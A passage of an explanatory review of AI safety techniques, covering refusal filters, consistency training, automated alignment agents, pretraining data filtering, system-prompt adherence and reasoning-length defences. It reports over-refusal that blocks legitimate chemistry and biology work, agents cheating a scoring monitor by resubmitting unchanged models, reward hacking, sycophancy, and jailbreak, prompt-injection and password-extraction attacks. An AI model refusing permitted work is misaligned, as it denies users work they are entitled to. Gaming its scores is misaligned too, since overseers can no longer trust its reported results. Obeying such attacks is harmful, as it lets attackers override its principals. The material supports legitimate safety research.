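FAR.AI's prices reflect all the defenses an attacker must get past to obtain a harmful answer, including refusal training, filters and monitors, so they don't measure how much each layer contributes.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index, published in December, that has the same difficulty in a different form. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and one of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so any filters in those services count toward the score. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its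 own machines without filters.

This is a sensible way to measure what a determined person could get, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. It is less useful for measuring how well developers have trained their models. A proprietary model might score high because it has a strict filter, even if the model itself is easy to persuade. An open-weight model with a low score might be safe enough inside a product that adds a filter. Only comparisons among the open-weight models isolate the effect of the weights.

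In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the layers from outside. They asked 19 models for help with protein design, using 47 sets of three prompts. Each set requested the same task for three proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one belonging to the most tightly controlled group of organisms and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models.

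Weidener and colleagues attribute this mainly to the service rather than to the model's weights. In a separate test with 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model was marked as a content-filter block. When the researchers varied the system prompt, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. A filter that enforces its own rules regardless of the system prompt would produce this stability. They also note that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, but this adds little evidence because their scoring automatically assigned that code to filter blocks.

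Even when a block clearly comes from the filter, the model might have refused the request anyway. Testing this means running the same attacks with the filter switched off, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2025. For a proprietary model, only the developer can arrange that.

On the 15 harmful prompts, neither layer gave some systems much protection. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 responses, while Grok 4.20 refused all 75 times. Its successor, Grok 4.5, was the cheapest model to defeat in FAR.AI's test two months later, which suggests that how often a model refuses plain requests is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks.

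### Legitimate work that filters stop

A filter can have a low refusal rate across all traffic and still block specialists often. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, which is written at graduate level. On real chats about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of messages and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. If one message in 1,000 came from a research chemist and a filter blocked a quarter of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.025 percentage points, but the chemists would find the assistant close to unusable. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so part of the problem is that small filters are poor at chemistry. Probes may not help here, since Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests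 more often than the external classifiers did.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells risky biology requests from safe ones with Youden's J, the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A system that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. One weakness of J is that it counts refusing the riskiest prompts as a success, even though those in the main benchmark ask for legitimate research.

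Refusals do more damage when an assistant works through many steps by itself. If it is designing a protein by calling a series of programs, one refusal partway through can end the whole job.

Security work faces a similar problem, since the details needed to fix a flaw are often the ones needed to exploit it. There is little public evidence that filters have stopped such work. *the refusal nobody tests for*, an article in the Forward Future newsletter, cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the AI company Hugging Face could not get a closed model to help it investigate a security incident, and used an open one. The account is secondhand and leaves unclear whether a filter or the model itself refused. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models.

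### Failures that no category covers

A filter screens for categories that someone has defined in advance. The training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers labeled requests about other crimes, such as making a fake ID, as harmless, so the classifiers learned to leave those requests to the model. Developers can add a category with new rules and synthetic data without much manual work, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

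Most of the failures in earlier sections, from the missing carbon monoxide warning to answers that agree with a user's mistaken view, don't fit such a category. A filter for dangerous content isn't designed to stop an answer that is false but not dangerous. Instructions hidden in a web page may also look harmless, so defending against them requires other methods.

Even if a classifier could recognize that an answer lacks an essential warning, blocking the answer would be wrong, because someone with a generator during a power outage needs an answer that includes the warning rather than a refusal.

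It might be more useful to send the flagged draft to an editor, much as Anthropic's first stage sends suspect exchanges to a second stage. A false alarm would then add an editing pass instead of blocking the user's answer, so the filter could flag drafts on much weaker evidence. The editor would still need to be able to recognize the carbon monoxide risk.

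## What does further training fix that a wrapper cannot?

When a paired test shows that a model answers a plain prompt correctly but an altered version incorrectly, developers can train the model to answer the altered prompt as it would the plain one.

### Answering as if the hint were absent

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests two versions of this method. Both start from a clean prompt x, such as an exam question, and a prompt x′ that adds a misleading hint, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

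One version matches outputs. Let y₀ be the answer that the model gives to x before any training. The developers then fine-tune the model to write y₀ in reply to x′, by minimizing

−log p(y₀ | x′)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model supplies its own targets and nobody has to write them.

The other version matches activations and never looks at the answer. Let h(t, l, x′) be the activations at token t and layer l while the model reads x′, and let h₀(t, l, x) be the original model's activations while it reads x. Training minimizes the average, over tokens and layers, of

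‖ h(t, l, x′) − h₀(t, l, x) ‖²

The average covers only the tokens after the hint, where the two prompts are identical. A preliminary experiment suggested that this might work. Overwriting Gemma 2 2B's activations on the hinted prompt with those from the clean one made the model resist the hint 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

Five models were trained on questions from three exam and reasoning sets, then tested on MMLU. For each model, the table gives the percentage of questions on which it did not pick the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on MMLU without hints.

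| Model | Resisted the hint: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched | Accuracy: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

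The Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, gained only about 3 points from output matching and lost about 1 point of accuracy. Activation matching lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points for almost no gain. Fresh training targets mattered a good deal, since training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced its accuracy to 66.4% and made it follow hints more often than before.

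Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests as they refuse plain ones. Output matching cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless questions that look harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one small set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Activation matching caused less over-refusal but stopped far fewer attacks (52.2% and 24.0% still succeeded). The training included no examples of harmless requests that the model should accept. Adding them is the usual remedy for over-refusal, so a developer could probably reduce it.

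### Applying the method to preferences

A stored preference can replace the hint. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, similarly describes sycophancy as behavior that changes when only the user's preferences change. The method applies unchanged to the vegan who asks what natural language processing is. The clean prompt is the question alone, x′ adds the diet, and the answer should stay the same.

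A relevant preference is harder. Suppose x′ adds "Prefers short, simple answers" and the target is the model's long answer to the plain question. Training then teaches the model to keep the carbon monoxide warning but also to ignore the user's preference. Matching activations has the same drawback, because it pushes the model to process the question as if the preference weren't there.

A developer could get around this by having an editor shorten the long answer, checking that the warning is still there, and training on the result. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for PrefEval when they trained on answers produced with a reminder. Rate matching might also work. It is one of four methods that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compare in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, and it uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested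 answer about as often with the hint as without it. Applied to preferences, it could keep the choice of answer steady while letting the style vary.

Even perfect consistency has a ceiling, because it only brings back the answers that the model gives without the preference, including the wrong ones.

PERG's main case, in which a preference should change an answer's presentation but not its facts, still needs its own test. The closest published tests seem to deal with personal details instead. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) uses direct preference optimization on three models, with pairs that favor helpful answers over ones distracted by an irrelevant persona. The preferred answers sometimes state that the persona is irrelevant, which might look odd to a user who never brought it up. *PersonaDual* trains a model in two stages, first to reason in two separate ways, with and without the user's background,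 and then to choose between them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies consistency training to lists of biographical facts that lead a model to take on someone's character. Its training data describe Adolf Hitler, and its tests cover 43 other figures.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

Users are sometimes right, and an assistant that learns to ignore them will also ignore good corrections. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods (output, activation, rate and attention-pattern matching). They then took questions the models got wrong unaided and added a hint at either the right answer or another wrong one.

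Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is because a model can minimize the training objective by ignoring the hint altogether. The training data didn't discourage this either. Only 239 of the hints were correct, and in 144 of those cases the hint disagreed with the training target, which was Gemma's unhinted answer. Output matching therefore trained Gemma to give an answer suggested by a correct hint in only 95 of the 1,213 examples.

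Using the correct answers to choose better targets did not solve the problem. It mostly weakened the overall effect of the training, so the model followed both good and bad hints more often. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising method from Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who made hints correct half the time and rewarded right answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Their models maintained their performance when the hint was right.

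The position of the hint also mattered. Every training hint came before the question, and when a hint came at the very end of the prompt instead, matching activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the harm. Spreading the training hints over four positions made output matching work at the end too, though on Llama it halved the benefit at the front. These are small models that answered with a single letter, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a deployed assistant, but a developer who tests only wrong hints, always in the same place, will still miss both problems.

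Consistency training can also spread a fault instead of removing it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) fine-tuned open models to have various faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell by about 50 percentage points under output and activation matching. Sycophancy rose by an average of 10 points under output matching and 19 under activation matching, although the results for output matching varied too much to be conclusive.

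Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to the starting models. Theirs were already so sycophantic that even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, and training taught the models to copy those answers. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in pretrained-only Llama models but barely changed it in instruction-tuned ones. Developers should therefore check the answers to clean prompts before training on them, as Irpan and colleagues did for harmful requests.

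### Ten failures and a team of AI agents

Consistency training is one of many training methods, and finding the best one for a given failure takes a lot of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents for this search. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions or use answers from a stronger model as training data.

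| Failure | Behavior that the benchmarks penalize | Further test, kept from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback on new questions |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | An unseen kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Unseen text games |
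| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | New occupations and scenes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | A different set of regulations |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | Choices in text games |
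| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowledge | Science questions |

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 50% to 90% closes 80% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

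The gains differed widely between failures. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. In a test of which parts of the setup mattered, two runs of the complete setup closed only 23% and 29% of the gap for sycophancy. On the tests withheld from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked when used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations of up to five turns, where another model invented new scenarios to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

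The agents tended to settle on one kind of training for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods fine-tuned the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning on safe answers with edits to the direction in the model's activations that governs refusal, and some agents later switched to preference optimization.

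The winning method for deception and the best idea from a human researcher were both forms of consistency training. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true, so that the model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one. These pairs target the weakness that Gupta and colleagues found, but the benchmarks did not measure how well the model still accepts true statements.

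For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

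The approach was also tested on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. Sonnet was optimizing for this audit, so the comparison somewhat favors the model trained on its data.

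### Where training falls short

Agents that search for higher scores can find ones that reflect little real improvement. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, and the result did not generalize. Their monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark's format. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

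Chen's results come from failures that existing tests can score. Failures that no benchmark captures well are a broader worry. To train against missing safety warnings, for example, a developer would first need something like Cahyono's checklists, on many more questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated work on research tasks where success is hard to judge may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

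Training may also change less of the model than one would expect from the model's scores. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training works mainly on the first few words of a reply. Once an attacker gets the model past those words without a refusal, the model tends to keep complying. They suggested training on replies that begin by complying and switch to a refusal partway through.

More recent evidence of shallowness comes from inside the model. After consistency training, Gupta and colleagues took a small group of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) known to carry hints to the answer, and reset them to the values they would have had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So training had weakened the hint's signal, but the same heads still carried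 it.

Later fine-tuning can reactivate a route that still exists. When Gupta and colleagues gave the trained models 125 more steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the Gemma versions lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original Gemma more prone to follow hints, and after subtracting that effect, the researchers could not distinguish the relapse from zero. Safeguards against dangerous knowledge have done worse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous material, and found that it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text.

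Further training can also introduce new faults. The over-refusal in Irpan's experiments is one example, and Janus-7B's neglect of preferences after training on preference data may be another. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs.

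In Chen's study, the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the study's check on general ability, but that check rules out only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. If chance alone were moving the scores, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times, though this figure is rough because the runs shared test prompts. For an assistant that has to follow an operator's rules and a user's preferences, such a loss could cancel much of the benefit of further training.

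### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Post-training struggles to remove what a model already knows, so some researchers have tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to remove text on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, while the looser one used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

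The ordinary model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 35% on multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, where chance is 25%. The questions were chosen so that models could not guess the answer from the options. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had essentially no effect on their general knowledge.

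The knowledge was also hard to restore. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, restored none of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker, although assembling good material on a truly dangerous subject might be harder.

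Filtering does not help if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on an open-book version of the test, in which they read a biology paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It interfered with the models' use of the abstract, but fine-tuning easily removed it. Using both protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

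A company that runs its own assistant has good reason to combine layers. Pretraining leaves out the dangerous biological knowledge, and limits on search tools and filters on inputs can keep it from coming back through the prompt. The company could also give trusted biologists access to a database withheld from everyone else. Someone who has downloaded the model can ignore these outer layers. But a person who can find the right paper to paste into a prompt could often just read it, so the model adds less to the danger.

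### Pretraining for behavior

Filtering seems to work less well on behavior than on facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with other methods to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness, rewrote harmful passages to explain their context and risks, and turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also added moral lessons in the style of ordinary web pages and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, while over-refusal rose modestly.

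O'Brien and colleagues later compared a version of this model trained on filtered data with an unfiltered one. The filtered version was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. These results cast doubt on filtering alone, not on the full recipe. Their explanation is that a developer can remove specific scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but a willingness to comply needs no special knowledge. Exposure to bad behavior may even help a model learn what to avoid.

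Adding good examples looks more promising. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how training a model on text about AI shapes its own behavior. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One version's training data contained almost no such text. For two others, about 1% of the training data consisted of millions of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

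In the test, each model chose between two actions as an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but none were written for the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
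|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Almost nothing | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad conduct | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good conduct | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations the added documents had not covered. It also persisted through a full course of post-training, with over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

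The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because the safety examples dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content, not with deception or the pursuit of power. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about bad conduct chose badly less often than the ordinary model, which fits the idea that a model learns to avoid what it has seen. Picking the right option in a dilemma also differs from behaving well in everyday use. Documents about assistants that keep safety warnings in short answers might have a similar effect, but that would need its own experiment.

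### What remains without the wrapper

Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when someone runs the model without the original prompts, filters or editor. For example, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the fewest bad choices even without a system prompt. The protection is only partial, because an owner of the weights could weaken it with further training.

Training can also give a model knowledge or skills it never had, but most of the post-training described above makes good behavior more reliable in a model already capable of it. Consistency training copies the model's own answers, and 74% of the methods in Chen's study drew on text the target model had written. Teaching something new can take far more effort, judging by *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning much longer than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed by post-training.

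If even the answer to the plain question lacks the carbon monoxide warning, consistency training would only reproduce the omission. The developer has to train the model on material that explains the danger of running an engine in an attached garage, or have the software fetch that material each time someone asks.

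## Can decoding, longer reasoning or steering stand in for training?

Generation-time fixes change the decoding, the reasoning length or the activations without changing the weights. The fairest test of whether any of them can replace training is to try both on the same problem. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for system prompts, which models often fail to follow even without an attack.

### Training a model to keep to its system prompt

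Mu and colleagues first ran a stress test in which they added rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The rules called for specific text under specific conditions. Five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, did reasonably well with a few rules, but their success fell toward zero as the number rose to 20. The test contained no conflicting instructions, hostile messages or long conversations. Real system prompts in the researchers' collection averaged 5.1 rules, and some had far more. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores no longer represent current models, but the comparison of methods is still useful.

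The researchers collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each prompt and wrote about ten user messages for it. Half of the messages conflicted with the rules, and the other half fit them so the model would not learn to refuse everything. GPT-4o's answers to the resulting 18,497 messages were the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For direct preference optimization (DPO), the researchers built 9,968 pairs of answers. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o, and the rejected one was the worst of three from Mistral-7B, which broke the rules more often than GPT-4o. They mixed both sets with existing public data.

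They then ran five tests:

- Handwritten: 239 messages that fit or clash with one of 14 system prompts kept out of training.
- Distractors: 504 conversations that contain 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.
- Rules: games and simple security tasks in which users try to get the model to break a rule.
- Password: attacks from an online game in which players trick a model into granting access or revealing a code.
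- Format: precise constraints in the system prompt, with the task itself in the user's message.

The table gives the percentage of cases that Llama 3.1 8B passed. The first row is the ordinary instruction-tuned model.

| Further training | Handwritten | Distractors | Rules | Password | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| SFT | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
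| DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

Neither SFT nor DPO was enough by itself. SFT alone cut the score on distractors by more than half, and DPO alone made the model easier to trick into revealing its password. Together they raised all five scores by 18 to 28 points, and the small model overtook GPT-4o mini on every test.

The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Mu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on their SFT mixture and compared it with the same model trained on an equal number of examples with generic system prompts. Their mixture added 3 to 10 points per test. DPO then added 4 to 42 points on four of the tests and nothing on the rules test.

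Following a system prompt also seems to be a partly separate skill from following a user's instructions. When the researchers moved the format constraints from the system prompt to the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 66.6% to 77.9%, but the Llama 3 8B model trained on the better data scored slightly higher with the constraints in the system prompt.

Mu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, which gives agents tasks in settings such as a banking app and plants hostile instructions in what they read. On its easiest tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.24% to 0.91% after SFT and to 0% after DPO. Under attack, the agent completed 24.85% of user tasks before SFT, 31.82% after SFT and 28.18% after DPO.

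These percentages fit a test of 330 cases with 14, 3 and 0 successful attacks. The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could easily be. Zero successes in 330 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. The confidence intervals for task completion also overlap (21% to 30%, 27% to 37%, and 23% to 33%). Some of the original model's resistance may also have come from a lack of ability. It failed three-quarters of the users' tasks, so it probably failed many of the attackers' tasks as well.

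### Amplifying the system prompt during decoding

Classifier-free guidance, a method that comes from image generators, aims at the same goal without training. For each token, the model computes its probabilities twice, once with the system prompt and once without it. The decoder then exaggerates the difference that the system prompt makes:

score(w) = log p(w | without) + γ [ log p(w | with) − log p(w | without) ]

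When γ = 1, the terms computed without the system prompt cancel, leaving ordinary decoding. Raising γ above 1 gives the system prompt more influence than usual.

Suppose the system prompt restricts an assistant to sales emails, and a user asks for help with a TV subscription. To simplify, suppose only two tokens can come next, one that begins a polite refusal and one that begins the forbidden help. The refusal token has probability 0.6 with the system prompt and 0.2 without it, so the other token has 0.4 and 0.8. At γ = 1.5, the weights before rescaling are

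refusal: 0.6^1.5 / 0.2^0.5 ≈ 1.04

help: 0.4^1.5 / 0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.28

The refusal token's new probability is 1.04 / (1.04 + 0.28), or about 0.79. At γ = 2 it would be 0.90.

Exaggerating the system prompt's effect can also promote nonsense. A token that is very unlikely with or without the system prompt might still be a thousand times more likely with it, and a large γ would boost that token. Mu and colleagues therefore excluded any token whose probability with the system prompt was less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

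They tried values of γ up to 2. The table compares ordinary decoding with the best γ for each test.

| Test | Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 → 57.7 | 66.5 → 68.2 |
| Distractors | 63.3 → 78.8 | 81.3 → 83.9 |
| Rules | 62.3 → 64.0 | 85.3 → 86.6 |
| Password | 55.4 → 61.0 | 77.8 → 79.7 |
| Format | 66.6 → 77.2 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

Picking the best γ after seeing the scores slightly overstates the method's benefit, but at a fixed γ of 1.5 the ordinary model still gained 1 to 15 points. The starting scores differ from those in the training table, especially on the rules test, perhaps because the cutoff for unlikely tokens stayed on at γ = 1. Comparing the guided model with the table's 54.9% on that test would make guidance appear to add 9 points, but changing γ added less than 2.

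Guidance improved the ordinary model nearly as much as training did on distractors, and more than half as much on format constraints. It fell well short of training on the rules and password tests, which contain the most hostile messages. Mu and colleagues suspect that guidance amplifies the model's existing tendency to follow the system prompt. If so, it should help when the model follows its instructions only partly, and help less when a clever message has made the model abandon them, because the system prompt then has little effect to amplify.

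The trained model gained at most 2.6 points from guidance, although it still failed a third of the handwritten cases and so had room to improve. Training seems to already provide most of the benefit that guidance can offer. The comparison favors training in one respect, because the training data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, while guidance uses only the model's own probabilities.

An operator could apply guidance to a single line of the system prompt by leaving only that line out of the second run. For the generator question, amplifying a rule about safety information might keep the carbon monoxide warning in the answer, while amplifying the whole prompt would also strengthen "Prefers short, simple answers". Mu and colleagues tried a version of this on the rules test. Leaving out only the detailed rules worked slightly better than leaving out the whole prompt. Nobody seems to have tried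 this on user preferences.

The researchers also tested a second pass, in which the model edited its own answer to follow the system prompt better. This raised the ordinary model's scores by 4 to 8 points on three tests and lowered them by about 4 points on the rules and password tests. The trained model's scores changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Another method, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt, had little effect.

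### What longer reasoning helps with

Reasoning models do something like double-checking before they answer. In Mu and colleagues' tests, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 27 points on distractors and 18 on handwritten cases, but it was barely ahead on the rules test and a point behind on passwords. They suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant instruction in a cluttered context more than it helps resolve a conflict. o1-preview's success with a reminder after 300 turns of PrefEval is consistent with this. But o3-mini and GPT-4o were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

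In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long two 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent reasoning. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. An attacker filled the passage with instructions to answer "42", or with dozens of examples of wrong answers. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack length, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, the success rate first rose and then fell, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attack. Instructions planted in a web page also succeeded less often with longer reasoning, and their success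 rate reached zero in most settings.

Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning effort | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
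| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. This gain is useful but far short of the near-immunity in the arithmetic tests. The top three levels were equally vulnerable to recycled prompts.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They prompted a model for its final answer if it reached the limit, and added "Wait," to make it continue if it stopped early. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35%, and kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their prompts,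 which explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data. They argue that longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply that rule.

Both studies found weaker benefits for harmful requests. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, but an automated attacker that could rephrase its request up to 25 times soon succeeded at every level of effort. The attacker often reworded the request so that it no longer showed bad intent. For example, when asked how people in the past got away with plagiarism, a model gave general information. The grader counted this as a violation, although it arguably broke no rule.

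Zaremba and colleagues explain this by listing four requirements for a safe answer: the model must separate instructions from data, clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them to the case at hand. They find that more reasoning helps with the last requirement, and say that their work doesn't address the other three. On this account, longer reasoning might fix an answer about generators from a model that knows about carbon monoxide and has been told to keep warnings, but it would do little for a model that has no rule about what a short answer may leave out. Okite and colleagues' mixed results with step-by-step prompting on PERG also suggest that reasoning doesn't reliably counter the effects of preferences.

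### Where longer reasoning backfires

Attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which left it more vulnerable. They also found that at every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of reasoning runs, where the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops, than in typical runs. The length may be a result of the problem rather than its cause, but operators can still monitor for unusually short or long reasoning.

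Making a model think longer can also reduce its accuracy even when no one is attacking it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that extending a model's reasoning with prompts such as "Wait" first raises accuracy and then lowers it. Using the same budget for several independent lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote gave up to 20% higher accuracy than longer thinking.

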